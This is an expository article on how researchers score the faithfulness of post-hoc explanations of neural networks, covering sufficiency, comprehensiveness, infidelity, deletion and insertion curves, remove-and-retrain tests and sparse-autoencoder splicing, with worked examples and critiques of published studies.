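# Measuring whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to what a model computes

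## What a faithfulness score compares

Interpretability research tries to establish what neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, not from rules written by a programmer. Some researchers therefore design models with a simpler, readable structure. Others apply a separate method to a finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a set of scores on the input words, a classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal numbers, or a diagram of the components behind some behaviour.

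A post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model, so it can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

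Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot score faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the decision. A faithfulness score therefore has to compare the explanation with the model itself, and it has to allow for degrees, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something. The comparison must also be able to show that an explanation is unfaithful, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from the philosophy of science.

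Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers have no agreed way to compare all the numbers a model computes with a short description. Anyone with access to the model can record those numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is therefore slightly off when it attributes the difficulty to nobody being able to observe a model's decision process directly, so that researchers have to work with proxies.

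### A small language model and its parts

A language model is a network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example with invented numbers, a model receives the text "The film was dull and slow, and the reviewer called it" and gives "bad" a probability of 0.8, "good" 0.1, and all other tokens together 0.1.

The model turns each token into a vector and processes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it holds at a given layer and token position is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's main language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write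 the total at layer L, leaving out normalisation steps, as

residual stream at L = input embedding + sum over layers 1 to L of (attention output + MLP output)

Since the total is a sum, a researcher can overwrite one component's term. Replacing part of the input or the model with a substitute is called ablation, and the substitute is called the ablation value. The usual choices are zero, a mean over many texts, a blurred copy if the input is an image, or the value from another input. None of these is neutral. Zero may be a value that the later layers never normally receive, so the output can change because the activation is unusual rather than because information was removed. A value from another text is typical of what the later layers receive, but it carries information from that text.

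A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a concept from activations. In the film example, it might learn to tell harsh reviews from kind ones using the activation at the last token. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into simpler units. Its encoder turns the activation h into a long list f of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

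f = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

training loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most latents to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. For example, if the activation at the last token is (3.0, 0.5), c is zero, and the only active latent has value 2.8 and direction (1, 0), then the reconstruction is (2.8, 0) and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. A researcher who finds that this latent is active mainly on unfavourable reviews might label it "negative judgement".

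The squared error gives no hint of whether the missing 0.5 matters to the layers above. To find out, researchers use splicing: they run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation. Suppose the probabilities become 0.6 for "bad", 0.3 for "good" and 0.1 for the rest. One way to measure the damage is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "bad", the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51. (Loss recovered, a common SAE score, sets such a rise against the damage from ablating the activation altogether.) Another is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original distribution p with the new distribution q over all tokens:

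KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Counting "the rest" as one token, the splice has a KL divergence of 0.12. A different splice might leave "bad" at 0.8 but cut "good" to 0.01 and move the difference to the rest. Cross-entropy loss would not change, but KL divergence would be 0.17, higher than for the splice that weakened the right answer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports KL divergence alongside top-1 agreement, the share of prompts on which the most probable token stays the same. Both of the invented splices above would pass on top-1 agreement.

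### Four questions a score may answer

With these parts in hand, a researcher can test an explanation of the film prediction in quite different ways:

- Does the output change when someone removes the named inputs? If an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed, puts "dull" at the top, deleting "dull" should make "bad" less likely.
- Does the output survive when a reconstruction replaces an activation? This is the splicing test.
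- Do the named internal parts have the claimed effect? Ablating the "negative judgement" latent should lower "bad". Overwriting it with its value from a kind review, an interchange intervention, should raise "good".
- Does the explanation take the same steps as the model? If the model first combines "dull" and "slow" into a judgement and then picks a word to fit it, a faithful account has that intermediate stage too.

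A splicing score measures behavioural fidelity, which is agreement between outputs. An explanation can pass this test without being mechanistically faithful, which requires agreement between steps.

If removing "dull" changes the output exactly as an attribution predicts, that result has no bearing on whether an SAE has captured the activations in between. A spliced reconstruction can keep the output intact even when the label on one of its latents is wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be non-causal or illusory. A latent can also have the claimed effect on the output through a very different route from the one in the explanation. Two models can make the same predictions but differ in which inputs matter to them, so *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on using open models to explain closed ones, scores agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions separately.

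The widest gap is between a model's outputs and the steps it takes to compute them. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input, even though one swaps neighbouring items and the other merges sorted halves. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much faithfulness testing relies on what they called the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The sorting programs are a counterexample to this assumption, whose merits Jacovi and Goldberg left for later work.

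The problem arises for transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate what a model component outputs given its input. Researchers swap components for transcoders to build a replacement model, then trace the connections between active units to find a circuit, a subset of the machinery that supposedly carries out a task. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's computation because it replaces only one step at a time, but that toy cases of divergence are easy to construct. A cross-layer transcoder, which also writes to later layers, has more room. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a Boolean toy model whose computation is known, such transcoders replace several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matches the model's behaviour.

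### Three scores for the same inputs

Even the question about removing inputs can be scored in more than one way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) breaks any such score into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number.

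Write s(x) for the probability the model gives, on input x, to the output under explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed two scores for a set R of selected words:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency is good, because the selected words alone keep the prediction up. High comprehensiveness is good, because the prediction falls without them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score for an attribution φ, with one number per feature:

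infidelity(φ) = average over perturbations I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here I is a change to the input, φ·I is the drop in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, sufficiency makes one comparison and rewards a high score on it, while infidelity makes many comparisons, penalises prediction errors and takes the mean. They recast eight published criteria this way, including insertion curves, which restore features in order of importance and average the model's score along the way. The recasting does not change how any of the criteria ranks explanations.

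The account covers only changes to the input of a fixed model. Shanklin and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that remove features and then retrain the model. The account also doesn't cover splicing or ablating internal parts, although those methods involve the same three decisions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared three faithfulness scores for circuits, using the same prompts and interventions, and found that each score misranked some pairs of circuits relative to how well they reproduced the model's behaviour.

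Two sound scores can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 OR x2 is 1, and the input is (1, 1). In the film review, this would be a model for which either "dull" or "slow" is enough to predict "bad". Suppose also that the explanation is "x1" and that we remove a feature by setting it to 0. Keeping only x1 gives the input (1, 0), and the output is still 1, so the sufficiency gap is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. Removing x1 gives (0, 1), and the output is again 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible value.

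Both numbers are correct, because x1 is enough to produce the output, and the output does not depend on x1 as long as x2 is present. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats a low sufficiency gap as a sign that the explanation has left out no important feature, but this explanation has a low gap and leaves out x2, which by symmetry matters exactly as much as x1. It would be just as wrong to take the comprehensiveness score of zero as proof that x1 is irrelevant.

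Infidelity does not break the tie, because the best-scoring attribution depends on the perturbations. If the evaluator removes one input at a time, the output never drops, and the best attribution is (0, 0), which gives neither input any credit. If the evaluator only removes both together, every attribution that adds up to 1 gets a perfect score, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6). With all three removals weighted equally, the best attribution is (1/3, 1/3). Its infidelity is 1/9 rather than zero, because no fixed pair of contributions can describe an OR. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that several established attribution methods, including plain gradients and Shapley values (a way of sharing out a total that comes from game theory), each minimise infidelity under some choice of perturbation. Infidelity is therefore a useful common framework for those methods, but a poor way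 to choose between them until someone justifies the choice of perturbation.

The disagreement can also reverse a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on/off features. Its score is 20 when all four are on, and switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three attributions, using the top two features of each as the selected set.

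| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each faithfulness score ranks a different attribution first, and any two scores order at least one pair of attributions differently. The attribution in the top row exactly predicts how much the model's score drops when any single feature is removed, but its sufficiency is very poor because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20. These disagreements arise even though the model is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

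### Purpose, or one correct metric

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that refining these scores will not reveal which one is true. The claim "this prediction rests on these features" is incomplete until the purpose of the explanation is specified, and that purpose has to justify the choice of score. Their test case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. If a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, a Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names the missed payments and the inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. The Shapley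 ranking is defensible if the notice should divide up responsibility, but it looks worse if the notice should help applicants find the error or weakness that matters most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails when two factors are present and either is enough to raise the score, because correcting just one changes nothing and so neither is counted. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of score open.

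Some researchers had earlier hoped instead for one correct metric. Yeh and colleagues tried to develop a single fidelity measure, although they conceded that it might not capture everything a good explanation needs. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted the field to formally define when a method is faithful enough to use, and allowed that the answer could vary by task and input. DeYoung and colleagues also wanted standardised metrics, but did not consider the question of which ones to use settled. A practical argument for a single metric is that a lender who may choose the purpose could also choose the score that makes its notices look best. Shanklin and colleagues would have evaluators publish the specification they chose and their reasons for it, which would reveal such a choice but not prevent it.

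They have the stronger argument about scores for inputs, because in the OR case no further fact about the model would make sufficiency right and comprehensiveness wrong. But their account assumes that the model's outputs are the standard of accuracy. They acknowledge a rival conception, on which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation follows it, and they treat the disagreement as one about what faithfulness is. That disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn what the model computes. At the input (1, 1), the explanation "x1 and x2" has perfect sufficiency and perfect comprehensiveness whether the model computes OR or AND.

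## Removing inputs: deletion, insertion and retraining

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require choosing a cut-off for how many of the top-ranked features belong to the explanation. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this choice by trying many cut-offs and averaging the results. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two curves for image classifiers, alongside an attribution method of the same name. At the time, researchers usually checked a heat map against regions that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that such a match cannot show what caused the model's decision, since a model may recognise a boat by the water around it.

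### The two curves

A deletion test on one image takes five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the attribution.
2. Record the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the intact image.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked pixels, say the first 5%, with a substitute value, and record the probability of the same class again.
4. Continue down the ranking until none of the original pixels remain.
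5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

In a deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends both tests to object detectors by replacing the class probability with a measure of how similar the model's output is to the original detection.

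If the evaluator takes n equal steps and records the probabilities p0, p1, ..., pn, the trapezoid rule gives

area = (1/n) · (p0/2 + p1 + ... + p(n−1) + pn/2)

Suppose two attribution methods, A and B, rank the pixels of one image differently, and the evaluator removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The table gives invented probabilities for two ways of replacing the removed pixels.

| Method and substitute | Intact | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | All removed | Deletion area |
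|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, zeros | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| B, zeros | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| A, blur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| B, blur | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.425 |

For A with zeros, the area is ¼ · (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.375. A looks more faithful than B when pixels are replaced with zeros, but the order reverses when they are replaced with a blurred copy of the image, even though the model and both rankings are unchanged. This could happen if A's top pixels affect the model's output mainly through their colour, which zeros erase and blurring preserves.

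Evaluators also differ in how many pixels they delete or insert. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that studies typically compute the curve over every pixel, but some use only the first 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Stopping early means that a method's score depends only on the pixels it ranks first.

Deletion and insertion can favour different heat maps too. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they restore secondary evidence sooner. The paper uses this difference to explain why its own method leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion. It prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary black image. That advantage holds only early in the curve, since replacing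 every pixel with black produces the same black image.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to both curves is that these altered images are unlike the training data, which contains few photographs with blacked-out regions. As with zeroed activations, the output may fall because evidence was removed or just because the input is unusual, and the curve cannot distinguish between these causes.

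In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the substitute matters on real data. Their classifier is a transformer that divides a breast MRI scan into small patches and labels the scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Black masking and white masking fill the patch with values far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Minimum-intensity masking uses the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking stops the transformer's attention modules from drawing on the patch, without replacing its values. The table shows the deletion areas for patches removed in random order and for four heat-map methods, all of which use gradients inside the network.

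| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The top two methods change places. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with black masking, Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 and 0.010 in the next two columns, and they tie with attention masking. But their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. The same two methods lead in all four columns, and HiResCAM is always the weakest of the four methods, so Poolpol and colleagues go further than these areas support when they conclude that rankings depend strongly on how one removes the patches.

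The random row gives stronger evidence that the substitute matters. With attention masking, the best methods have an area 0.176 below that of random removal. With black masking, the gap shrinks to 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. Black squares lower the model's confidence at about the same rate wherever they fall, as one would expect if the model were reacting to the squares and not to the missing tissue. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed out-of-range values in general, but such values do not always ruin the test, since white masking separates Grad-CAM from random order by 0.077, with no overlap between the intervals.

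They favour attention masking as the most principled option, but it requires a transformer, and a scan with most of its patches missing is still unusual. Their classifier got only 57% of the test scans right, so the exact gaps may not carry over to stronger models.

The results also depended on the stopping point. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout had the smaller deletion area, 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM, while Grad-CAM scored higher on insertion, 0.637 against 0.621. Some heat maps are specific to one class, while others, such as raw attention maps, are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below random. Part of the gap between a gradient method and an attention map may therefore arise because only the gradient method's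 map is specific to the class being explained.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Deleting whole words from a prompt raises the same objection, so in 2024 Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test for language models. It keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, and sets the input vector of every dropped word to zero. It then measures how far the next-token distribution moves, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common:

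H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( sum over tokens t of (√p(t) − √q(t))² )

Let H0 be the distance between the original output and the output when every input vector is zero. The soft counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

Soft-NS = max(0, H0 − H(original, mostly important words kept)) / H0

Soft-NC = H(original, mostly important words dropped) / H0

Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design unfairly favors methods that give high scores overall. (A decoder-only model, the type behind most chatbots, generates each token from the text before it.) Such methods keep more words, so the output stays closer to the original. On film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the widely used Integrated Gradients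 method kept 18. Random scores also got the higher Soft-NS, 0.132 against 0.089.

The repair is to raise every score to a power α, which the evaluator chooses separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a common target π:

(1/m) · (s1^α + s2^α + ... + sm^α) = π

For example, if the words in a four-word text have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, the average score is 0.315 and the original test would keep 1.26 words on average. For a target of 0.5, raising the scores to the power α = ½ changes them to 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the test keeps two words on average. The words' ranking by score does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

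With this control, random scores ranked last on average Soft-NS for both the Llama model and a Mistral model. On Soft-NC, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan also proposed an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which had the best average Soft-NC on both models. On one of the models, that lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions where Soft-NC exceeds 2 because the metric is not capped at 1. Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on that model when averaged over the other four datasets.

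They also ran a version that freezes the attention weights at their values from the unaltered text, so that only the content of the dropped words can change the output. Neither version fully answers the original objection because, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, a text with some input vectors set to zero may still differ from any natural text.

### Training an explainer on the test

If a good curve makes an explanation faithful, one could train an explainer to produce good curves. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this with Ra-NEM, a second network that attaches to a frozen image classifier. During training, Ra-NEM ranks the pixels of an image, keeps the top k for a random k, and overwrites the rest with zeros, a blur or random noise. Its loss is

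loss = − s(x with only the top k pixels kept)

where s is the classifier's probability for its original class. Averaged over k, this is the insertion area with a minus sign. Picking the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing operation with no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM uses a smooth approximation during training.

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on four classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It had the highest score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in one pass, without further optimising it for the image, and so can focus on the wrong area.

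It is harder to tell whether the higher scores mean more faithful explanations. On one classifier, Ra-NEM stayed ahead of RISE with all three substitutes, although its lead shrank from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. But Ra-NEM was trained on all three, so the comparison did not test it on a new kind of removal. A further check measured how much of the image one must remove to change the predicted class, and it also used zeros.

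Møller and colleagues also point out that randomising the classifier's weights changes Ra-NEM's heat maps, and they infer that Ra-NEM has not merely learned to outline the main object. This inference is weak because Ra-NEM takes its input from the classifier's hidden layers, so randomising the weights would also disrupt a network that only drew outlines.

They prove that, with a single substitute, the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area, but their formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first. The usual test removes the top-ranked features first, and the equality then fails, so optimising one curve does not necessarily optimise the other. For the earlier OR model at the input (1, 1), for example, both areas are 0.75.

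In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a new network to produce explanations that do well on ten faithfulness scores at once, including deletion, insertion and a form of infidelity. They generated heat maps with existing methods, discarded any that fell below a threshold on any of the ten scores, and trained the network on the rest. The training loss also rewarded correct predictions of how much each removal matters. When they ranked the network against the existing methods on the same ten scores, it came first or joint first on all 12 tasks. Once trained, it runs without access to the model it explains, so if that model changed, the explanations would stay the same until someone retrained the network.

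Guo and colleagues justify the approach by proving that one attribution can be optimal on all ten scores. The proof assumes an attribution whose feature scores, when summed, put every possible set of removals in the right order, but no such attribution exists for the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues. In that model, removing feature 1 alone does more damage than removing feature 3 alone, and removing feature 2 alone does more than removing feature 4 alone, so features 1 and 2 must have the larger summed score. But removing 3 and 4 together does more damage than removing 1 and 2 together, so 3 and 4 must also have the larger sum, which is impossible.

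The general risk is that an explainer learns which removals disturb the model most. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wang and Wang that optimized the deletion score directly and found removal orders with very large effects on the prediction. Such an order can exploit the model's response to strange inputs and reveal little about why it made its prediction on the intact input. The method in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score better, so the improvement applies to a different classifier.

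### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the altered inputs familiar. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with a fixed value such as the average colour.
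3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times for each attribution method and each share of pixels, and average the results.

A large fall in accuracy supports the attribution, because the new classifier was trained on inputs with the same gaps and still could not recover what was missing. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a ranking that deliberately put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made a bad ranking look good. When they retrained the classifier, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the removals reached the informative ones.

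On real images, many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. Either the methods were poor or the test was misleading, and later work found at least two faults in the test.

First, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If an attribution marks a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new classifier can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues tested for this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) by training a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. Precise attributions can therefore look worse than random ones, whose scattered holes have no shape that reveals the class.

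The other fault is that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained, and the new model may use different inputs. Suppose that the label y is 0 or 1 equally often and that the data contains two copies of it, x1 = x2 = y. The original model outputs x1 and ignores x2, so "x1" is a faithful explanation and "x2" is not. If we set x1 to 0 without retraining, the model always outputs 0 and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Setting x2 to 0 has no effect, so deletion distinguishes the two explanations. Under ROAR, the model trained without x1 learns to use x2 and gets 100%, and the model trained without x2 also gets 100%, so both explanations receive the same bad score.

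Hooker and colleagues knew that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR, describes it as more of a guide to a dataset's key features than a measurement of one model.

### Filling the gaps

Rong and colleagues responded to the leak with a test called ROAD, for remove and debias. It replaces the fixed value with noisy linear imputation, which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has weight 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the four direct neighbours have brightness 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 · 0.6/6 + 4 · 0.3/12 = 0.5, plus noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. The filled region has no sharp outline, so its shape is much harder to recover. Because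 the images look less strange, ROAD can skip the retraining and test the original model.

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) chose ROAD for this reason and because it takes less computation. They used it to compare explanations across several traffic-sign classifiers and concluded that pruning, which removes a network's least important weights, makes explanations more faithful. Under ROAD, an explanation scores better when accuracy falls more sharply, but a pruned network might also be more sensitive to missing pixels in general. Comparing models therefore requires a baseline for each one, which is how much its accuracy falls when random pixels are removed.

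*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers because of the leak in standard deletion and insertion. The scores had standard deviations of at most 0.003 across three random seeds, so imputation noise does not explain the rankings, but this repeatability does not show that the scores are unbiased.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attributions. Blurring uses only the heat map, so it cannot add information about the model, and a faithfulness test should not reward it. A likely cause is that imputation or a retrained network can easily reconstruct isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large connected gap. Blurring joins scattered pixels into connected regions, so removing them does more damage.

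Many attribution methods define a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, such as a black image. Cai and colleagues argue that if imputation replaces removed features with something other than this baseline, the test measures the effect of a different change from the one the attribution describes. They also argue that generative models, which can produce more realistic replacements, leave the evaluator with less control over what has changed.

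In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) audit systems that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They regenerate the video features with parts of the content missing and compare the detectors' scores. When they trained the generator to make its altered versions differ from the original, the scores tracked the size of the change, not the content removed. So they trained the generator on reconstruction alone, and removing the outcomes of the events in a video then changed all six detectors' scores far more than removing the same number of random items. But the targeted and random removals became indistinguishable when they did not also train an embedding of the video's content to separate altered from unaltered versions.

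### Keeping the top features, and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues re-examined retraining in November 2025 and traced ROAR's odd results to negative scores. An attribution gives a pixel a negative score when the pixel counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most negative pixels remain longest, and they can reveal the class.

A pen stroke might appear in 100 images of handwritten digits, 70 of them ones and 30 of them sevens. ROAR removes the stroke from the ones, where it is the main evidence for the prediction, but leaves it in the sevens, where it counts against the prediction. An image with the stroke originally had a 30% chance of being a seven. After the removal the chance is 100%, because only the sevens still show the stroke, and the retrained model can learn this. Cai and colleagues give a general proof, though it relies on an approximation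 and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class.

A pixel that supports the correct class can get a negative attribution. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes with raw scores of 0, so each has probability 0.5. If a pixel adds 0.5 to the correct class's raw score and 1 to the other's, the probability of the correct class falls to 0.38. The pixel's attribution is then positive when measured on the raw score of the correct class and negative when measured on its probability.

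One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Cai and colleagues emphasize another, which is to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and then retrain. In this test, high accuracy counts in the explanation's favor. They also propose KAFT-C, a version that needs much less computation. It starts from the original model, freezes its hidden layers and retrains only the final layer, which turns the hidden features into class scores. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

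They tried the tests on three attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IG for feature i = (x_i − b_i) · average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed.

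| Test and dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, MNIST (low is good) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| ROAR, CIFAR10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain, MNIST (high is good) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep and retrain, CIFAR10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep and retrain, STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
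| KAFT-C, MNIST (high is good) | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| KAFT-C, CIFAR10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| KAFT-C, STL10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Every method did worse than random under ROAR. On the MNIST digits, a new model given only the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels under Integrated Gradients got 97% right, which fits the account of negative scores well. Every method did better than random on the other two tests, and Integrated Gradients did best on both. However, its lead on CIFAR10 with full retraining is well within the variation between runs.

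It is less certain that the new tests are right. Cai and colleagues had no independent record of which pixels their models used. On theoretical grounds, they expected Integrated Gradients to do best, and they counted its first place as support for their tests. But on a larger transformer, Swin-T, Integrated Gradients did no better than random, and they blamed the attribution method.

They offer a good reason for that failure. For f = (x1 − x2)², the gradient is zero everywhere on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Both features therefore score zero, even though resetting either one alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. Still, the experiment cannot show that the test is wrong if a win for Integrated Gradients confirms the test and a loss counts only against Integrated Gradients.

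In the example with two copies of a feature, retraining from scratch gives 100% accuracy whether the evaluator keeps only x1 or only x2, so the explanation that falsely names x2 gets a perfect score. KAFT-C detects the false explanation if the model's hidden layers discard x2, because the final layer then receives no information about the label and accuracy falls to 50%. If the hidden layers pass both copies on and only the final layer ignores x2, retraining that layer lets it use x2 instead, and the false explanation gets 100% again.

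*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the model, but independently of the explanations. It fine-tunes on inputs with random features missing, then uses the same model to score every attribution method. Because the gaps in the fine-tuning inputs are random, their shapes contain no information about the class. During scoring, it removes random subsets of the features under test to keep the gaps similar to those in fine-tuning.

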